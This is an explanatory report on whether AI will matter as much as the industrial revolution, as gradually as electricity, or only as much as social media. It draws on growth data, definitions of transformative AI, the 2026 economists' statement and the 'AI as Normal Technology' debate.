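# Could AI running on silicon matter as much as the industrial revolution, or only as much as social media?

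## What it means to compare AI with the industrial revolution

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming, diagnosis and research. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much these systems will change the world, and they usually express their views by comparing AI with an earlier technology. The boldest comparison is with the industrial revolution, the shift to coal-powered machine production that began in Britain in the late 18th century and led to sustained growth in income per person.

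Most answers take one of three views. The large-scale view is that AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution or more, because silicon chips would let people manufacture thinking much as engines let them manufacture physical power. The gradual view is that AI is a major technology whose effects will take decades to arrive, as electricity's did. The small-scale view is that AI matters only about as much as the internet, the smartphone or social media.

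How much governments need to change, and how quickly, depends on which comparison is right. Schools, taxes and labour law can adjust over a generation if AI is like electricity, and most of them will need little adjustment if it is like social media. But if machines come to do most of the work, a state that relies on taxing wages will have to find another source of income, possibly quickly. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, made the point in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

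That release accompanied an open statement signed by sixteen Nobel laureates. The statement says that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this "could" transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories, including Paul Krugman from the political left and Niall Ferguson from the right.

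The signatures are good evidence that economists now take the comparison seriously, but weak evidence that it is correct. Someone can sign a sentence that uses "may" and "could" while thinking the outcome unlikely. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on long-term technological prediction, presents one signatory, Daron Acemoglu, as a sceptic who limited his own analysis of AI to ten years and doubted forecasts that run further.

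### Coal, machines and growth

Until the 18th century nearly all the energy people used came from plants. Grain fed workers, hay and oats fed horses, and wood heated houses and furnaces. All of these need land, so a country that wanted more iron had to grow more trees for charcoal on ground that could have fed people or horses. The historian E. A. Wrigley put this constraint at the centre of his account of the industrial revolution. Coal removed it, since a mine takes up hardly any farmland. At first coal supplied only heat. The steam engine then turned heat into motion, so coal could replace muscle as well as firewood. Machines used that motion to multiply each worker's output, so one person minding a powered spinning frame made as much yarn as many people at hand wheels.

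On the large-scale view of AI, human minds limit output today as farmland once did. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a move from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck (it limits total output however cheap everything else becomes) to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce.

But a steam engine alone was not enough. Heron of Alexandria built a working one in antiquity and no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other conditions were missing. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) find no consensus among historians that any single technology has produced change on this scale. Clusters of technologies produced such change, perhaps together with social conditions. They add that AI may be such a cluster, since the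 same methods yield language systems, image recognition and robots.

Growth figures show the size of the break. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2017) reports the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output per person, given below in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The growth rates and doubling times are calculated from those estimates.

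| Period | Output per person | Average growth a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiquity to 1800 | between 90 and 200 | under 0.1% | over 800 years |
| 1800 to 1850 | about 200 to 300 | 0.8% | about 85 years |
| 1850 to 1900 | 300 to 679 | 1.6% | about 42 years |
| 1900 to 2000 | 679 to 6,539 | 2.3% | about 31 years |

The figure for the years before 1800 is a high estimate. Even if the whole climb from 90 to 200 had happened in the last thousand years of that period, growth would have averaged about 0.08% a year.

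Doubling times make small differences in growth rates easier to grasp. The doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate. Before industrialization, growth in income per person of 0.1 to 0.2% a year was a good long-run record, and at that rate income takes 350 to 700 years to double. At 1 to 2% a year, it takes 35 to 70. Over a sixty-year life, growth of 0.2% a year raises average income by about an eighth, a gain that one bad harvest could hide, while growth of 2% more than triples it.

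DeLong's series is one of several reconstructions. Angus Maddison's better-known series puts income before 1800 higher, which makes the later rise smaller, but both show a clear break. The period also stands out because growth continued, whereas earlier societies had good centuries that faded. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone borrow the economic historian Joel Mokyr's description of the industrial revolution as a "phase transition", meaning a change after which the old rules of the system no longer hold.

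The industrial revolution was slow, however. Its usual dates in Britain are 1760 to 1830, and Muehlhauser places the bend in many worldwide measures somewhere between 1800 and 1880, with the large gains arriving decades later. A technology could therefore match the industrial revolution in size but take three generations to do so. The large-scale and gradual views disagree about both size and speed, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

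### Six measures over three thousand years

Income leaves out much of what people care about. Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for measures of human wellbeing and power with usable estimates from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. He chose six: life expectancy at birth, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, the share of people living in democracies, and war-making capacity, which he used as a stand-in for technological power in general.

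All six lines turn sharply soon after 1800, and no other change in the record comes close. Average life expectancy changed by perhaps five years in all the centuries before industrialisation, then rose by about 36. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's population, more than any other catastrophe on his list, but it had no lasting effect on any of the lines. For a modern comparison, he notes that a universal cure for cancer would add about 2.8 years to life expectancy in the United States. That is less than a tenth of the worldwide gain since industrialisation, so a technology can be a great success and still matter far less than the industrial revolution.

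Much of the early part of the chart rests on very little measurement. For life expectancy and poverty, Muehlhauser drew slowly rising lines to represent what historians seem to believe. His data on democracy begin in 1800, and he set every earlier year to zero. The figures for energy and war-making are estimates by one scholar, Ian Morris, and cover only the leading regions of the West and the East. Muehlhauser found no long-run data for happiness and social ties, and *The pursuit of well being metrics and evidence* also warns that evidence about past wellbeing in general may not exist. The six lines are also not independent of each other, because richer societies tend to live longer and use more energy.

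*How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), a blogger's reply to Muehlhauser, accepts the size of the change but asks how abrupt it was. Anything that grows by a steady percentage looks flat and then explosive on an ordinary scale, but appears as a straight line on a logarithmic one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted world output and war-making capacity on a logarithmic scale and still found a bend, so the choice of scale alone doesn't explain it.

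The chart doesn't show what caused the change. Muehlhauser assumed that the industrial revolution did, and called the assumption "quite plausibly wrong". The chart also shows little about how the people who lived through the change fared. *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*, from the University of Leeds, recounts how historians still argue over whether industry made workers' lives worse or rescued them from older miseries. The chart does show how large the change was, so anyone who compares AI with the industrial revolution is claiming a larger effect than that of any war, plague or invention in recorded history.

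### What would count as transformative AI

People usually call AI on that scale transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), because he wanted to know whether any cause the organisation might fund could compare with the most significant developments in history. The rougher of his two definitions covers AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

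The detailed one has three alternative tests, and passing any of them is enough:

- AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or that earned over half of the world's wages.
- An application of AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

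Karnofsky thought the detailed definition would probably, though not certainly, imply the rough one. The gap between them matters more than he suggested. AI could pass the test about jobs, which measures only ability, while employers, regulators and customers kept most people in their jobs and the economy changed little. It would then fail to meet the rough definition, which requires the world to change.

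Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most people misunderstood the term. They took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, which is usually a far smaller change. In a footnote he added that AI's effect might be "locked in" well before anyone feels it, as the effect of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810. Dating the change from when it becomes inevitable is reasonable as history but awkward as a test, because someone could declare the test passed in a year when every economic statistic was normal, and no one could show otherwise for decades.

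Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformative AI, all of which involve practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Plain "transformative" AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Only "radically transformative" AI changes the basic measures of human progress as the industrial revolution did. The scheme is sensible but can confuse readers, because the gradual view predicts AI at the middle level, which Karnofsky would not call transformative. From here on, this report uses the word in Karnofsky's sense.

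Electricity is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam and computing are others. Proponents of the gradual and large-scale views agree that AI is or will become a general-purpose technology, but disagree about whether it is more than that. Such technologies can take a long time to show up in economic statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) examines this puzzle for AI.

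*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) counts AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average, according to a blog summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Productivity is output per unit of input. The most common measure divides output by hours of labour alone, while total factor productivity divides it by labour and capital together (National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, 2025). In practice, statisticians calculate the growth of total factor productivity as a remainder. RAND, a research institute, takes the growth of output per hour and subtracts the parts that come from better-skilled labour and more capital per worker.

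Suppose the historical average is 1% a year, a round figure for illustration. The threshold is then 3 to 5%, a rate at which the same labour and capital would produce twice as much after 14 to 23 years. That would be extraordinary, but it is a smaller multiple than in the industrial revolution, which raised the growth of income per person roughly tenfold or more. This measure could also understate AI's effect. If firms replace workers by buying enormous numbers of chips, much of the extra output will be attributed to added capital, and the growth not explained by labour or capital could stay modest even as the economy changed radically.

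*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and existential risk, uses the strictest of these definitions, which requires machines that, without help, perform every economically valuable task better than people do. Four imaginary futures show how much the definitions differ.

| What happens | Karnofsky, rough | Karnofsky, detailed | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
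|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads over decades and does about as much as electricity did | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| AI could do most 2016 jobs at human cost, but few employers use it and growth hardly moves | Fails, unless later change is locked in | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Total factor productivity grows at four times its old rate for twenty years, with people still doing much of the work | Arguable | Arguable | Passes | Fails |
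| AI does every paid task better than people, and firms use it | Passes | Passes | Very probably passes | Passes |

People who argue about AI often mix up these columns. If a new system outperforms professionals on some tasks, that is evidence about what AI can do, so it is relevant to Karnofsky's detailed definition, but it is much weaker evidence about growth. A flat productivity figure casts doubt on the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but it doesn't settle what the systems will be able to do.

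### Three meanings of dominance

Some people who expect AI to matter on this scale also expect it to dominate, but "dominate" has three meanings that are easily confused.

The comparison can mean that AI produces most of an economy's output and human labour contributes little. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero even though people still have some work to do.

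The comparison can also mean that some states or firms gain power over others, as industrial countries did over the rest of the world in the 19th century. In another paper in the same volume, Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argue that countries that import AI from a few monopolistic suppliers could lose jobs and purchasing power at once, even if the AI makes them more productive.

Finally, it can mean that AI systems gain power over people. This is a claim about who makes decisions, and it does not follow from either of the others. Engines have done most of the heavy work in rich countries for more than a century, and the countries that had them first used them to rule others, but people still made the decisions. Unlike an engine, an AI system can choose between courses of action, and economists in the same volume already model AI agents as independent parties that negotiate and trade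 in markets. But an agent that trades on its owner's instructions is still under the owner's control, so dominance in this sense would require people to lose the ability to overrule it.

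## The case that AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution

The large-scale view rests on an argument that fits in five steps:

1. Engines replaced muscle, but people still had to do the thinking, so the supply of thinking could grow only with the number of trained people.
2. Computers can do that thinking.
3. Factories can make computers in ever larger numbers.
4. The supply of thinking limits how much the world produces and how fast it invents.
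5. So manufacturing thinking could change economic growth as much as engines did.

Few historians would dispute that engines left the thinking to people. Kevin Drum, an American political blogger, argues in Jabberwocking's *Please God, no more about the Luddites* that AI would be different. The industrial revolution mostly replaced muscle and still needed plenty of brains to run it, he writes, while AI would replace the brains too. *A personal letter on transformative AI*, written in 2026 by an employee of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, adds that the printing press spread ideas but people still had to come up with them. Computers are a partial exception because they took over arithmetic that rooms full of clerks used to do, though people still chose what to calculate.

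Far more people, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, doubt that computers can do the thinking. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports his view that current models can't read a room or connect distant ideas. Acemoglu also thinks that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Arguments for the small-scale view mostly dispute that computers can do the thinking. If AI only drafts, searches and summarises, it has taken over only some of the chores around thinking, and this argument for an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution fails.

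Factories can make chips, but people dispute whether the chips and the electricity to run them will be cheap enough. A machine that does accounts as well as an accountant but costs ten times the accountant's salary adds almost nothing to the world's supply of accounting. Cost is the main reason to compare silicon with the brain.

Most of the economic debate is about whether a shortage of thinking holds back output. Karnofsky argues that it does, because the agricultural and industrial revolutions both came largely from new technologies and ideas that people developed using their intelligence. The objection is that output also depends on many other inputs. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a million extra researchers won't finish it sooner. Models of growth under automation differ mainly in how much weight they give such bottlenecks.

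Even if all the premises hold, the size of the effect depends on what limits output next. Coal freed the economy from its dependence on farmland, and growth then continued for two centuries, so the next hard limit must have been a long way off. If AI made thinking abundant, the economy might run short of energy, materials or legal permission much sooner. People who expect gradual change often accept most of the premises but dispute the pace, because they expect firms to need decades to reorganise around AI.

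### How its holders put it

In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky argued that the world had seen two "epochal events" in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, so it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. He also gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, a stronger claim that he based mostly on conversations with technical advisers, chiefly three friends, rather than on this history. He warned that his advisers weren't a representative sample of researchers. One of the three friends, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky later put the probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

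In Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky also argues that growth cannot continue at its pace since industrialisation, because the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms to sustain it for another 10,000 years. He concludes that people should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse.

The arithmetic is right. At 2% annual growth, output after 10,000 years would be about 10^86 times what it is now. But this barely limits growth over the next century, when 2% a year would multiply output by about seven, which no law of physics forbids. The arithmetic also doesn't establish whether growth will explode or slow down. Karnofsky needs the argument about AI to make an explosion more likely than a slowdown.

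Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, thinks AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics very gradually and unevenly. But if AI ultimately replaces human labour in most domains, he expects a period of unusually profound change, whose closest historical parallels would be the industrial revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when farming began.

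On this account, the gradual view applies while AI helps people work, and the large-scale view applies once it has replaced most of them. Someone could therefore hold both views, expecting thirty years of change like the spread of electricity, then change like that of the 19th century. The disagreement is then about whether and when AI will replace most workers.

Others who hold this view expect faster change. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, names the plough and the steam engine as precedents but suggests that this time the world could become unrecognisable within decades or less. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts more firmly that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the industrial revolution, and gives a detailed scenario to show how. According to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates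 and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI would amount to "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". This is more a slogan than an estimate, because there is no standard unit for measuring industrial revolutions.

A scenario like *AI 2027* can show that a series of events is coherent, but it is much weaker evidence that those events will happen. The prediction also concerns superhuman AI, so it assumes that computers can do the thinking, the premise critics most often reject.

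### "We Must Act Now"

Such predictions used to come mainly from people in or near the AI industry. "We Must Act Now", an open statement published on 13 July 2026, brought some economists closer to this view. The economists who organised and published it were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

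The text makes two conditional claims, about AI's power and its effect on the economy, and names risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI now, and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. Axios attributed the broad agreement to the text's "tight and vague" wording.

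Some of the more than 200 people who signed at the launch have a stake in AI. They include OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic (Reuters, *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*). Korinek heads Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). Companies that sell AI benefit when people believe its effects will be enormous, though warning of mass job losses is an unusual way to promote a product.

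The independent economists are more interesting, because at least two of them forecast nothing like an industrial revolution. Three weeks before the launch, Lichtenberg reported Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by roughly 0.55% over a decade, or about 0.05% a year. Acemoglu signed even though he expected firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded two days after the launch, he said he would now revise his figures upwards "a little bit, but not radically". Models had advanced faster than he expected, but useful applications had developed slowly.

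The economist Tyler Cowen, who had also signed, interviewed him. Cowen said he would be shocked if AI didn't add at least half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth, as computers did in the late 1990s, and he completely rejected the "crazy utopian or dystopian estimates". That half point is about ten times Acemoglu's published figure.

Both men could sign the text because it commits them only to claims about what is possible. An economist might see a 20% chance that AI becomes radically more powerful within ten years and, if it does, a 20% chance that it outdoes the industrial revolution. She would then put the chance of both at 4%, and could still honestly sign both sentences about the future.

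Acemoglu's stated reasons for signing concern AI's direction and speed, and have little to do with the size of its effects. Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* quotes him as saying that he could not sign the first version, helped revise it, and agreed most with the ending about steering AI. Business Standard's *Economists, tech leaders urge governments to prepare for AI job disruption* reports his argument that if AI did to office work what robots did to manufacturing, but much faster, many people could lose their livelihoods even if productivity rose only a little.

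Some people also refused to sign for reasons unrelated to how large they thought AI's effects would be. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, didn't want to endorse policies that the organisers had yet to specify. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution accepted that AI "might have big effects" but objected to the call for action, because he was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine. Still, the signatures fit what Brynjolfsson told the New York Times, that there had been "a notable change in the profession". Many economists had assumed that AI would affect jobs gradually, but a good number now think a faster and larger effect is likely enough to prepare for.

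### Workers and horses

If machines can do mental as well as physical work, people may have no labour left that anyone will pay for. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Tractors first reduced the role of horses on farms and then ended it, and he expected new technology to do much the same to human labour. David Ricardo had a similar worry much earlier. Knowable Magazine recounts that after seeing what power looms did to cotton workers, he changed his mind about machinery and added a chapter to the 1821 edition of his *Principles*, conceding that machines may "render the population redundant".

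An owner keeps a working horse as long as its work earns more than its feed and stabling cost. Once tractors and lorries made pulling cheap, horses no longer earned enough to cover their keep, and owners stopped breeding replacements. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules at the start of the 20th century and about 3 million by 1960.

The decades before that decline should worry people. The number of working horses rose through most of the 19th century, even as steam engines kept improving, because railways needed horses to bring goods and passengers to the stations. An economist who studied horses in 1890 could have cited a long record of engines creating work for them.

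The standard reply is that people, unlike horses, own property, vote and can move to new tasks. Those who own enough land or shares would do well in an economy that ran on machines, but Acemoglu told Cowen that the vast majority of people earn their living in the labour market. Votes might protect everyone else, because voters can tax the owners or restrict the machines. People can also revolt, and Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that in the past, revolutions followed wherever 30 or 40% of new graduates could not find jobs.

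However, the replies about property and votes don't count against the large-scale view. If machines did nearly all the work and voters lived on taxes from what the machines produced, the change would be at least as large as the industrial revolution, though kinder. Only the reply about new tasks challenges the size of the effect, because it implies that human work will still matter. The evidence for that reply is good. Acemoglu, drawing on research by David Autor, says that new tasks account for about 40 to 50% of the work Americans do today.

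Drum answers that AI could do the new jobs too, and do them better and more cheaply. This follows from his definition of AI as something that can do whatever a human brain can, so it persuades only people who expect such a system to arrive. The history of horses gives his answer some support. Horses also moved to new tasks, from long-distance coaches to station carts, and ran out of tasks because pulling and carrying were nearly all they could do. But people can learn far more than horses can, and have so far kept finding work that machines do badly or expensively.

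### Two events in ten thousand years

Karnofsky's appeal to earlier transitions is a reference-class argument, which means he judges how likely an event is by counting similar past events. Drum complains that people who expect new jobs to appear are generalising from only one industrial revolution, but people who expect another industrial revolution have nearly the same problem.

Two events in 10,000 years is a rate of one every 5,000 years, or about a 0.4% chance in any twenty years. Karnofsky's own estimate for twenty years was at least 25 times higher, so nearly all of his confidence must have come from his beliefs about AI. He used the count only to show that such transitions happen at all.

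The agricultural and industrial revolutions differed in speed and effect. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and it increased population far more than income per person. Industry raised both within a few generations. Muehlhauser's chart of six measures begins in 1000 BCE, long after farming began, so it covers only the industrial revolution.

The count also depends on the source. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* recognises three basic modes of production in history (the stone age, agriculture and industry), with two transitions between them, and ranks electric power a level below. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* adds a larger event than either transition, the rise of *Homo sapiens*. Official bodies tend to list more revolutions. UN DESA, the United Nations' economic department, lists a first industrial revolution,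 a second one, and a revolution in information and communications technology. A 2025 feature in the IMF's magazine also describes the industrial revolution as the first of several.

Three revolutions in about 260 years would imply a roughly 20% chance of another in the next twenty. But the UN's list includes computers, so the next revolution might be no larger than that one. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution looks extremely unlikely in any one lifetime based on the short list, while the long list makes a revolution look fairly likely but much more ordinary. Most of the disagreement is about which list AI belongs on, which can't be determined from history.

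The shrinking gaps between the great transitions are only weak evidence that another is due soon. *Homo sapiens* appeared some 300,000 years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and machine industry about 250 years ago, so the second gap is about a thirtieth of the first. If the next gap shrinks by the same factor, another transition is due around 2100. But dating the species to 200,000 years ago, as many textbooks used to, moves the forecast to about 2275. Three events also give only two gaps and a single ratio, which is too little data to check whether the gaps shrink at a steady rate.

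Another problem is that people made these lists in hindsight. The steam engine is on every list because everyone now knows what followed. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all lived through the early decades of industrialisation, and none of them foresaw two centuries of rising income. A fair reference class would include all the technologies that looked as promising in advance as the ones listed, and many of those disappointed.

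The case for nuclear fission had much the same form as the case for AI: energy limits production, a kilogram of uranium-235 can release around three million times as much energy as a kilogram of coal, and factories can build reactors. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". The three premises were more or less true, but reactors were expensive to build, so cheap fuel did little to cut the price of electricity. Cochrane blames the people who "steered" nuclear power and others blame the difficulty of building the plants, but on either account the main limit was something other than fuel.

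## The case that AI is a major technology that will work slowly, like electricity

People who hold the gradual view expect cheap machine intelligence to do little until firms, hospitals and courts change how they work, which usually takes decades. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

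The essay's second sentence counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the many readers who take "normal" to mean "minor" are mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word to reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, acting on its own and perhaps superintelligent (far more capable than people). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they concede that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, and insist that they aren't sceptics. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan described the coming change as "perhaps on the scale of electricity, the various industrial revolutions". Mounk replied that anything on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal, and he is surely right about the word.

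Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that many steps separate training a better model from putting it to use. So models can improve very fast while the economy changes slowly. Interest in their essay surged after people were disappointed by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They found this strange because they had never predicted that models would stop improving. They wrote that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count as evidence against their view either.

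### From a language model to a changed economy

Theories of how inventions spread usually have three stages: invention, innovation (turning the invention into products) and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion in two, because people can learn a new tool on their own but can't reorganise a company or change a law alone. Narayanan follows AI that writes software through the resulting four stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference.

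| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd into the same methods |
| Innovation | A code editor built around the model | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability and the last details of a usable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with it | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
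| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan argues that the later stages also limit invention. Models have already learned what they can from the internet, he says, and must now learn by doing, so developers need people to use one version before they can build a much better one. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. According to the British magazine Prospect, the difficulty is unusual situations, which engineers discover mostly by driving.

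According to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, the argument implies that each round of AI progress must wait until the last is widely deployed. The analysis also reports a counterargument that a system good enough at programming may acquire general skills that let it master other work with little feedback. Programming is a weak example of Narayanan's limit, because a computer can test within seconds whether a program runs. Nursing or negotiation would be much better examples.

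A code editor has to be reliable as well as clever. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, might get each step right 95% of the time. It would then complete a twenty-step task correctly only about 36% of the time, and someone would have to check all of its work. In February 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan published a paper with Stephan Rabanser that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, as Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) explains. Narayanan similarly argues that passing the bar exam shows little about whether a model can practice law, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

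Demonstrations can also make a product look better than it is. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in the pair's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Simple operating systems are also common student exercises, so the agents may have drawn on existing ones. The five writers still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

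Once a product works, a company can offer it to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor used to dismiss the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. They now think it has a real cause, because people had years to get used to the internet while prices fell, but must decide about each new AI feature as soon as it appears. They estimate that instant deployment has made diffusion only slightly faster.

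Adaptation is the slowest stage. Thousands of firms now buy the same accounting package, so new staff already know it, auditors recognise it and the vendor fixes its security holes. If every office had software made just for it, people would have to find new ways to train staff, audit accounts and fix security holes. Public institutions can take far longer to adapt. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

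Narayanan and Kapoor also report that AI often speeds up parts of the work that weren't holding it back. Earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts, and regulation keeps many of the slow parts from changing. In law, competition can cancel the gain entirely. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many documents, neither is better off, and the judge has more to read.

This account is better at explaining why change is slow than why it might never happen. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their own essays, includes one from June 2026 titled *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Slow adoption can explain why AI hasn't replaced them yet, but the claim that it won't must rest on what the job involves. Narayanan's slides use radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, yet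 forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan doesn't think this is because of any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. That may be right, but it is a guess, and patients' trust or legal liability would explain the same facts.

### Electric motors in old factories

The standard historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David (1990). Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and David answered that electricity had once been just as disappointing. Inventors had a practical light bulb by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1899 only 3% of American homes (8% in towns) had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery. Their share didn't reach half until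 around 1920, some forty years after the first power stations.

The design of steam-powered factories explains much of the delay. One large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. As the History News Network describes, factories therefore had several floors built around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Owners placed machines where the shafts could reach them, even if materials had to travel back and forth across the building.

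At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* (Buteau) reports that this brought almost no measurable gain. The gain came from giving every machine its own small motor. Without the heavy shafts overhead, factories could be light, single-storey buildings, and managers could line up machines in the order of the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole shift from 1880 to 1930 and finds that electricity saved energy, but the larger benefit was more output from the same labour and capital.

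Owners had little reason to knock down a sound four-storey mill for a better motor, so the new layouts spread largely as firms built new plants. Power companies also had to build grids. Productivity began to climb only after about 1915, and partly because the American labour market changed after the First World War.

On this analogy, a firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that put an electric motor on its old drive shaft. It should expect little gain until it reorganises the work. The analogy is a good reason not to write AI off after a few years of flat productivity statistics, but it can't show that a boom is coming, because a useless technology would also produce flat years. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good precedent but would give two others equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without radical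 new technologies, and the boom that information technology brought in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early.

The forty-year delay may also be a poor guide to AI. Part of the delay came from having to rebuild factories, and an office can change its procedures without a new building. More importantly, an AI system may be able to help redesign an office, which a dynamo couldn't do for a factory. If so, AI would weaken some of the barriers that are expected to slow its adoption.

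### Steam was slow too

Steam took even longer than electricity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, according to the IMF feature on industrial revolutions. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect on national productivity. An industry that makes 2% of a country's output and raises its productivity by 5% a year, which is very fast, adds only 0.1 percentage points to national growth. Crafts placed steam's greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention.

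By the usual dates, the industrial revolution in Britain ended before the steam engine made much difference to the economic figures. An economist measuring steam's effect in 1820 would have called it a minor technology. Slow diffusion is therefore evidence against forecasts of upheaval within ten years, such as *AI 2027*, but it is hardly any evidence that AI will matter less than the industrial revolution did.

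Narayanan and Kapoor leave more room for a very large effect than the title *AI as Normal Technology* suggests. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in Asterisk magazine, they and their best-known opponents say that in the long run AI could automate most cognitive tasks, as machines came to do most physical ones. If that happens, a historian in 2125 might well rank AI beside the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor expect plenty of work to remain for people, including controlling AI, and they expect people to outperform the best systems in many jobs for at least fifty years.

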